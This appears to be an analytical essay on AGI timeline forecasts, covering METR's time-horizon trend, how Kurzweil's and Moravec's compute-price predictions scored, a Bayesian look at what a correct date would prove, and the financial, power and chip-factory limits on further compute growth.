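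OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. METR published its latest results on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These two figures are consistent, since going from 110 minutes to 40 hours takes about four and a half doublings. GPT-6 Astra was released in September 2026, 17 months after o3, so the horizon doubled about every 3.8 months. Before 2024, it doubled every seven months.

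Individual horizons are much less certain than the trend. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls forecasting in January 2026 that the longest horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because METR's suite contained few tasks that long. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for errors in the human task times. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but no variation of the analysis changed the trend's doubling time by as much as 10%.

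### The old arithmetic with a new variable

Someone who wants a date from this trend has to pick a task length that counts as enough and then calculate

date = start date + T × log2(required length / present length),

where T is the doubling time. Moravec's and Kurzweil's dates came from the same formula, with the brain's computing power in place of the required length. The table starts in September 2026 from a 50% horizon of 40 hours and from an 80% horizon of three hours, the figure that 80,000 Hours gives for tasks that models complete four times out of five.

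| Required task length | Success rate | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working year | 50% | Spring 2028 | End of 2029 |
| One working year | 80% | Mid-2029 | Early 2032 |
| A 40-year career | 50% | End of 2029 | Early 2033 |
| A 40-year career | 80% | Early 2031 | Spring 2035 |

These dates cover most of the range in which forecasters now expect AGI. Nobody knows which row is right, just as nobody in 1998 knew how much computing a mind needs. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo cut the time horizon he requires of an automated programmer, at 80% reliability, from three years to one because a new model had impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, this change brings the date forward by only about six months. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says it is unclear whether any finite horizon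 would be enough.

But Moravec and Kurzweil extrapolated an input to AI, whereas METR extrapolates an output, so forecasters no longer need to estimate the brain's computing power or assume that sufficient hardware will lead to intelligence. If chips had become cheaper half as fast but developers had built the same models anyway, METR's graph and the dates drawn from it would be the same. The AI Futures Project's model still uses effective compute, but not the amount of computing power that $1,000 buys.

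The new method also has a gap, between how AI performs on test tasks and on real jobs. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons estimated from METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI's models achieved on the company's own work, and 41 times as long as those for Google. OpenAI reported that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That suggests a 50% horizon of about three hours on real work, compared with 40 hours on METR's tasks.

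A constant gap would matter little, because a factor of 33 is five doublings, or 18 months at the current rate. A slower rate of growth would delay the date far more. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied, but four months of data from one company are not enough to establish a slower rate.

A unit of price-performance means the same thing at every scale, but an hour of human work does not, so Nguyen and Fithian recommend reading METR's time horizons alongside plots of how difficulty changes with task length. A straight line on METR's graph is therefore weaker evidence of steady progress than a straight line on a graph of chip prices, even though METR's graph measures something much closer to what the forecasters want to know.

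### How many independent forecasts there are

Agreement among forecasters adds evidence only if they could have disagreed. Most of the current forecasts draw on the same few measurements. Transformer's critique *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project calling METR's benchmark the best available "for extrapolating to very capable AIs". 80,000 Hours extrapolates METR's trend and also cites the AI Futures Project's projections. Cotra now works at METR. If METR's tasks are a poor sample of real work, all of these forecasts will be wrong for the same reason.

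The AI Futures Project's move to 2027 depended even more on a single source, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused some 80% of the speedup. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone had multiplied the pace by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a speedup by November below 4%. Outsiders cannot check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

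Lifland and colleagues also tried several simpler extrapolations, which mostly put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. This agreement is less reassuring than it would normally be, because the methods rely on data about the same company. One extends Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated, another extends what its staff report about their own productivity, and others start from METR's estimate for Anthropic.

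The group's dates have also changed quickly. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. By November they thought AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the scenario. Kokotajlo's median date for an automated programmer moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 between the start of the year and April. When forecasters' dates move this fast, their agreement with Kurzweil's 2029 may last only a few months.

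Shane Legg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that he formed his view around 2001, after reading Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He concluded from it that computing power and data would both grow exponentially for decades, which would make learning methods that can use them very valuable. He later wrote on his blog that AGI had an even chance of arriving by 2028, and he still thought so in 2023. Legg's date is not independent support for Kurzweil's, because it rests on the same argument.

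Legg did change the argument. He kept the growth of computing, added data and dropped brain scanning, which brought the argument much closer to how language models came about. If AGI arrives in 2028 or 2029, his version will deserve more credit than the original.

The forecasts may also have helped bring about what they predicted. In 2010 Legg and Hassabis, who were starting DeepMind, used the Singularity Summit, a conference Kurzweil had helped found, to meet the investor Peter Thiel, who put money into the company. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and OpenAI's founders started their laboratory the next year partly to keep Google from controlling AGI alone. The competition between the two produced many of the giant training runs. Some of this would presumably have happened without *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, only later. But if a forecast comes true partly because rich people believed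 it, its success is weak evidence that falling chip prices would have produced AI by that date on their own.

### How Kurzweil's other predictions scored

A forecaster with a reliable method should also do well on other questions. The two volunteer reviews of Kurzweil's 1999 predictions, both organized by Stuart Armstrong, test this. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) covers the first, in which nine volunteers graded the 172 statements about 2009. Of their 531 grades, 27% were "true", 15% "weakly true", 12% "cannot decide", 14% "weakly false" and 32% "false".

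Armstrong had more graders for the 2019 predictions. Of 46 volunteers, 34 submitted grades, and 24 of those graded all 105 statements, for a total of 3,078 grades. He asked them to judge the predictions against the world as it was in 2019, before the pandemic. The 24% counted as true included "weakly true" grades, and more than half of all grades were plain "false". The volunteers agreed unanimously on five statements, which they judged false. All five were about lifelike virtual contact, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images. The graders gave their highest marks to the prediction that a human underclass would still exist.

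Kurzweil had graded himself much more kindly, counting 86% of his predictions for 2009 as correct in a 2010 review. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* criticized his prophecies as hard to score, and readers of *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong's post on the first test, suggested why. Kurzweil knows what he meant, while a stranger who misreads a prediction will usually mark it false, because most random claims about the future are false. Many of the predictions also have several parts, and one reader who required every part to be right gave Kurzweil 10% to 20% on a sample where Armstrong, who gave partial credit, had found more than half at least weakly true.

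Two of Kurzweil's failed predictions for 2019 came true a year later. He had written that most teaching and most meetings would take place remotely, and in 2020 they did, because of Covid. Anyone who graded the predictions in 2020 would have counted both as successes for his theory of technological progress, although the theory had nothing to do with either.

One reader of the 2019 results guessed that there was a 15% chance that Kurzweil is basically right but ten years early, and a 25% chance that he expects everything to happen twice as fast as it does. Kurzweil forecast human-level AI for 2029, thirty years ahead. The first pattern would move that date to 2039 and the second to 2059. His general record therefore gives no reason to expect the forecast to come true in 2029.

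### What a hit would be worth

Bayes' rule can show how much a correct date should count. Call the method sound if the price of brain-equivalent computing really does determine roughly when human-level AI arrives. Then

odds after a hit = odds before × (chance of a hit if sound ÷ chance of a hit if unsound).

AGI's arrival within three years of 2029, from 2026 to 2032, counts here as a hit. This example assumes that a sound method would hit this window half the time, since its inputs are uncertain, and that someone in 1999 gave Kurzweil's method a 10% chance of being sound, or odds of 1 to 9. These numbers and the others in the example are illustrative.

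If the method is unsound, the chance of a hit depends on when AGI would have arrived anyway. Someone with no idea when that would be might treat every year from 2000 to 2099 as equally likely, which gives a seven-year window a 7% chance. A hit then raises the odds that the method is sound by a factor of 0.5 ÷ 0.07, or about 7, and confidence in the method goes from 10% to 44%.

That is far too generous, because it treats pure ignorance as the only alternative to Kurzweil's theory. Other theories also favor these years, including Legg's argument from data and scalable learning and Shulman's argument that AGI is most likely to arrive while compute is growing fastest. A theory in which AI depends on the largest machine anyone will pay for gives similar dates once companies start spending.

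| Chance of a hit if the method is unsound | Odds multiply by | Confidence after a hit |
|---|---|---|
| 7% (every year of the century equally likely) | 7.1 | 44% |
| 25% (rival theories favor the same years) | 2 | 18% |
| 40% (they favor them strongly) | 1.25 | 12% |

The number of predictions also matters. In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala analyzed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. Suppose these came from thirty separate methods, of which one was sound and nobody knew which. If each unsound method had only a 7% chance of getting the date right, the 29 of them would still produce about two hits, while the sound one would have a 50% chance of a hit. A method that hit would then have a chance of 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 2.03), or about 20%, of being the sound one. Kurzweil was already famous in 1999, so he wasn't singled out afterward for having the right date, and assuming thirty methods is probably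 too harsh. But someone who gives his method a 10% chance of being sound before considering the date should be able to explain why it deserves three times the chance of an average rival.

None of this has happened yet. At the end of 2026 the evidence is only that forecasters expect a hit, and a miss would lower confidence. With the middle row of the table, a miss multiplies the odds by 0.5 ÷ 0.75, which takes confidence from 10% to about 7%. If today's forecasts justify an even chance of a hit, the right figure for now is the average of 18% and 7%:

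0.5 × 18% + 0.5 × 7% ≈ 12.5%.

Agreement on the date has thus raised confidence in the method from 10% to 12.5%.

The calculation also leaves out how the price forecasts turned out. At the end of 2025, $1,000 bought nearly 60 times less computing than Kurzweil had forecast for 2023. If a miss this large had a 10% chance with a sound method and a 50% chance with an unsound one, it would divide the odds that his method is sound by five. Even if AGI arrived in 2029, confidence in the method would then be only about 4%, less than half of what it was before he made the forecast. Moravec's price trend held up, so this reduction would not apply to him, but his date for humanlike machines is about 2038, and AGI in 2029 would be a miss for him.

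## How long spending can keep compute growing

Most forecasts of AGI by about 2030 extend trends from years in which training compute grew fivefold annually. Most of that growth came from rising budgets, which face a limit that does not apply to falling chip prices.

### The ceiling on a budget

Training Grok 4 in 2025 cost about $500 million. If the cost of the largest run keeps rising 3.5-fold a year, it will pass roughly $1.2 trillion, or 1% of the world's yearly output, in late 2031. In 2035 a single run would cost more than everything the world produces in a year, and investors would have stopped paying long before then.

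Cheaper chips work differently, because they give a company more computing every year for the same budget. Physics limits them too, but that limit is far away. A budget can grow quickly only while AI is a small part of the economy. After that it can grow no faster than the economy does, which for the world is about 3% a year, and compute would then grow about

1.49 × 1.03 ≈ 1.53

times a year. Spending on AI therefore has to follow some kind of S-curve, and its ceiling is easier to estimate than most of those Modis tried to guess. The exception would be an economy that AI itself makes grow much faster.

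### Runs of nine months

Developers also get more compute by running a cluster for longer. The training time of leading language models has grown 1.4-fold a year, but a long run ends with old chips and old methods. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date and starts L years before it. The run gets L years of computing, on hardware and with algorithms that are L years out of date. If algorithms improve threefold a year and price-performance 1.35-fold, the effective compute is proportional to

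L × (3 × 1.35)^(−L),

which is largest when

L = 1 ÷ ln 4.05 ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

Epoch AI also estimates that the longest worthwhile training run is 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2, because a developer planning a longer run would do better to start later. It expects training times to reach this limit around May 2027 (90% confidence interval August 2025 to September 2029).

If training runs stopped getting longer, growth in training compute would fall from 5-fold to about 3.6-fold a year, unless developers added chips faster or spread one run over several sites. The limit on run length also depends on the pace of research. If algorithms improved only 1.5-fold a year, the best length would rise to about 17 months, and the longer runs would make up a little of the lost growth.

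### Growing faster than the chip supply

According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further since, but Epoch AI does not find the change statistically significant and thinks it could be a lull before sales of Nvidia's next generation of chips. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, and each dollar spent on AI chips buys 1.49 times as much computing power as a year earlier. Multiplied together, these two rates also give growth of about 2.5-fold a year.

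Leading laboratories have increased their compute faster than that by taking a larger share of the supply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year, from the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15% to 20% of the AI compute in operation, and the five laboratories with the most compute probably used less than half.

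That leaves room for the largest laboratories to grow faster than the world's supply of computing, but not for long. In Epoch AI's illustration, two laboratories together start with 20% of the world's AI computing and quadruple their own each year while the total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. If several more laboratories compete for the same chips, this growth must slow sooner. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. This gave Anthropic a large amount of computing without adding to the world's supply. In November, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

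Once the leading laboratories hold most of the supply of compute, their compute can grow only as fast as that supply. For it to keep growing fourfold a year, the whole industry's capital spending would have to rise about 2.7-fold every year (4 ÷ 1.49, where 1.49 is the yearly growth in compute per dollar).

### Who pays

That spending is already close to $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports a TrendForce forecast that capital spending by nine American and Chinese cloud companies will reach $957 billion in 2026, about double the year before, and exceed $1.5 trillion in 2027. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) attributes part of the increase to higher component prices, so not all of it buys more computing.

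The Next Web (2026) reported in July that operating cash flow at the biggest American cloud companies was growing about 23% a year, a third as fast as their capital spending, which would exceed it around the third quarter of 2026. Amazon had $1.2 billion of cash left after investment in the twelve months to March, down from about $26 billion a year earlier. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* notes that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had raised $85 billion by issuing shares, and that Amazon and Nvidia had sold bonds.

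The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) calls the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one market is now more likely to spread to others. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank's figures: the large cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025, and their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceed $4 trillion. The Bank credits AI investment with supporting world growth and did not predict a crash. But companies can outspend their income only while lenders expect the revenue to come. Goldman Sachs strategists estimate that five American cloud companies need about $300 billion a year in AI revenue to break even, according to the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026). 80,000 Hours puts current revenue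 from frontier AI at about $100 billion. The two figures cover different companies, so they are only roughly comparable.

### Power stations and chip factories

Turning money into computing also takes time. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, AI chips draw tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state. 80,000 Hours estimates that at current chip sales they will use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028, so another tenfold increase would take 40% or more. Companies could pay two or three times as much for electricity, because it is a small part of the cost of running AI, but the power stations would still take time to build.

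A gigawatt data center takes about two years to build, and a new chip factory four to five. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that every tenfold increase in a laboratory's computing adds about a year between planning a project and using the result. Investors want to see what one stage earns before they pay for the next, so longer construction also delays their decisions. On this estimate, OpenAI would own a trillion dollars' worth of computing around 2035, rather than in 2030 as a simple extrapolation suggests. The delay could be shorter, since xAI finished Colossus 1 in 122 days, though nobody has built a chip factory nearly that fast.

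Chip factories may become the tightest limit. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, and until recently its most advanced production lines mostly made phone chips, so AI chips could expand by displacing them. According to 80,000 Hours, AI chips now use about half of that capacity, so after one more doubling they could grow only as fast as TSMC adds factories. Those factories depend on lithography machines from one supplier, the Dutch company ASML. If ASML at full production can raise world chip output by only 20% a year from 2029, and chips improve by 30% a year, the supply of computing would grow about 1.56-fold a year.

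### Nesov's slowdown after 2028

Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) forecasts when the limit on spending will slow the growth of compute. Nesov compared the system that trained GPT-4 in 2022, which had about 24,000 chips, with one planned for 2026 in Abilene, Texas, which would have 400,000 to 500,000 much faster chips. The newer system would be about 160 times as fast, or 3.55-fold growth a year. It would cost $22 billion to $28 billion, and Nesov found that the cost of such systems was rising 2.35-fold a year. At that rate, a training system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. He considered $140 billion barely plausible and $770 billion out of reach unless AI had become far more capable by then.

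When budgets stop rising, only cheaper computing is left, which he put at 1.4-fold a year. Training systems would have become about 2,000 times as fast between 2022 and 2028. Repeating that would take

log 2,000 ÷ log 1.4 ≈ 22.6 years,

or until about 2050. With the 1.49 that Epoch AI has since measured, it would take 19 years.

The first part of the forecast has held up. Colossus 2 now has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, somewhat more than Nesov expected of the Abilene system. The system he forecast for 2028 would need about 15 million. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a pace that would reach 15 million in late 2028. But Meta's Hyperion is expected to have only 3.7 million by January 2028, so companies would have to link several sites to stay on Nesov's trend.

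Nesov also thought that each increase in compute would achieve less. Training a mixture-of-experts network at the scale he projected for 2028 might need 1,400 trillion tokens, while the largest datasets that developers had disclosed held about 40 trillion. He also saw no public evidence that reinforcement learning gave models new abilities instead of drawing out ones they already had.

Later evidence has weakened that last doubt. Reinforcement learning now takes most of the compute used in training, according to 80,000 Hours, and the time horizons METR measures have lengthened faster since developers adopted it. It also eases the shortage of text, because a developer can train the next model on solutions that a program has checked. But developers can no longer expand reinforcement learning much faster than their total compute, as they could when it was a tiny part of training.

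Readers also challenged the 22 years. One expected Nvidia's profit margins to shrink once demand stopped growing, which would make data centers 30% to 60% cheaper. Nesov answered that even a 60% saving equals less than three years of growth at 1.4-fold a year. Another reader estimated that chip production would grow 1.3-fold a year and chips would improve 1.2-fold a year, so the supply of compute would grow about 1.56-fold a year. Nesov accepted that investment would probably rise somewhat as the economy grew, and he moved his date to about 2045.

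A third objection, by contrast, is that chip designers pay for research out of sales, so if spending levels off, prices may also fall more slowly. Kurzweil's own model includes this effect. Nesov replied that advances in chipmaking take many years, so research funded in the 2020s may still be producing them in the 2030s.

### Revenue, algorithms and automated research

The slowdown Nesov describes happens only if AI has not become a transformative commercial success by about 2029, an outcome he did not particularly expect. His critics can therefore accept his arithmetic but dispute that condition.

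The best evidence that spending can keep growing is AI revenue. According to 80,000 Hours, frontier AI revenue grew 3-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at 5.5-fold a year over the first nine months of 2026. Even at threefold a year, it would reach $10 trillion around 2030, which is nearly a tenth of today's world output and enough to pay for Nesov's $770 billion system many times over. That much money could also fund more chip factories, easing another limit on growth. TSMC has invested $150 billion in the past five years, an amount the nine cloud companies now spend in two months.

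But 80,000 Hours also thinks that AI earning $10 trillion a year would be close to AGI. If so, revenue can keep compute growing well past 2030 mainly in a world where AGI has nearly arrived, and much less in the scenario Nesov describes, where AI remains only a useful assistant.

Better algorithms would partly offset a slowdown in either scenario. If budgets stopped rising but algorithms kept improving threefold a year, effective compute would still grow 4.5-fold a year, down from 15-fold now. A thousandfold gain in effective compute would then take 4.6 years instead of 2.6. But algorithmic progress itself depends on more experiments and more researchers. OpenAI's staff grew from about 300 in 2021 to 3,000 in early 2025, and no field can multiply its workforce tenfold every four years for long. If budgets stayed flat and algorithms improved at half the present rate on a logarithmic scale,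 or about 1.7-fold a year, the same gain would take more than seven years.

A slowdown in compute would also take time to affect AI progress. One of Nesov's readers guessed that if all growth in compute and hiring stopped, the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve. If so, a slowdown in compute by 2029 would become obvious in AI progress only around 2031 or 2032.

AI that does research could make up for the shortage of staff. 80,000 Hours thinks the resulting feedback loop might compress three to five years of progress into less than one. The loop may have started, since METR estimates that Anthropic is already advancing about twice as fast as before. But automated researchers need computing power for themselves and for their experiments, so they make the shortage of chips worse.

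AI could also design better chips, which would make computing cheaper. This possibility is closer to Kurzweil's original law of accelerating returns than anything else in the AI boom, but chip prices show little sign of it so far. Chips with faster designs would still have to be made in the same factories, and Epoch AI calls it very speculative that robots and AI will speed up construction.

### Another thousandfold

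GPT-3 and Grok 4 are separated by a factor of 1,600 in training compute. The time needed for a further increase of about that size is

years = log 1,000 ÷ log (yearly growth).

| Growth in training compute | What sustains it | Years to 1,000-fold | Date, starting from the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times a year | Everything continues as since 2020 | 4.3 | Spring 2031 |
| 3.6 times | The same, but runs stop getting longer | 5.4 | Mid-2032 |
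| 2.5 times | Training grows with world chip sales | 7.5 | Mid-2034 |
| 1.56 times | Chip factories set the pace | 15.5 | Mid-2042 |
| 1.49 times | Budgets stay fixed and only prices fall | 17 | Spring 2044 |

The growth rates in the faster rows are hard to sustain for as long as required. At fivefold growth a year, the cost of the largest run would rise more than 200-fold by 2031. Even the 2.5-fold path would require yearly spending on AI hardware to rise about fiftyfold over seven and a half years. Starting from $1 trillion, spending would reach $50 trillion a year, more than 40% of current world output.

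If AI does not transform the economy, compute growth will therefore probably start near the top of the table and move toward the bottom. If compute grows fivefold a year through 2028, 2.5-fold a year in 2029 and 2030, and 1.49-fold a year after that, it will reach about 156 times today's level at the end of 2030, roughly four years from now. Growing another sixfold, to 1,000 times today's level, would take nearly five more years, until the second half of 2035.

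### If AGI has not arrived by the early 2030s

Slow hardware would be hardest to blame for late AI if training compute kept growing fivefold a year. If that growth has continued since Grok 4 and lasts through 2031, the largest training runs that year would use more than 10^30 operations. That is at least 100,000 times the earlier estimate for thirty years of human thinking, even using Kurzweil's figure for the brain. If price-performance kept improving at the measured rate, $1,000 would buy more than 10^15 operations per second by then, over ten times what Moravec thought was needed to match a brain. If machines still could not do what an educated person does, the likelier explanation would be a missing idea or kind of data. Forecasters cannot use a price curve to predict when either will arrive.

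The question would be more open if compute grew 2.5-fold a year. Compute would then be about 100 times today's level at the end of 2031, and a defender of the forecasts could reasonably say that AGI needs ten times more than that, which would take another two and a half years. Cheaper chips would account for about 44% of the growth on a logarithmic scale, twice their recent share. A forecaster would still have to predict investment and factory construction to estimate when AGI would arrive.

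If budgets stopped growing, physical compute would grow only as fast as its price fell, roughly as it did before 2010. Kurzweil's and Moravec's assumption of a constant budget would then be true, though the budget would be billions of dollars instead of $1,000. Each tenfold increase in compute would take almost six years. Shulman assumes that the compute needed for AGI is equally likely to fall within any tenfold range. On that assumption, the chance of reaching it in a given year would drop to about a quarter of what it is when compute grows fivefold a year.

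A long slowdown could also delay AGI until the late 2030s. On the measured trend, $1,000 will buy Kurzweil's 10^16 operations per second around 2036, and Moravec expected humanlike machines in about 2038. AGI in those years would fit both men's reasoning better than AGI in 2029 would, provided it came because cheap machines had become fast enough. If it first appeared on a $100 billion system, the speed of a $1,000 computer would again have had little to do with the date.
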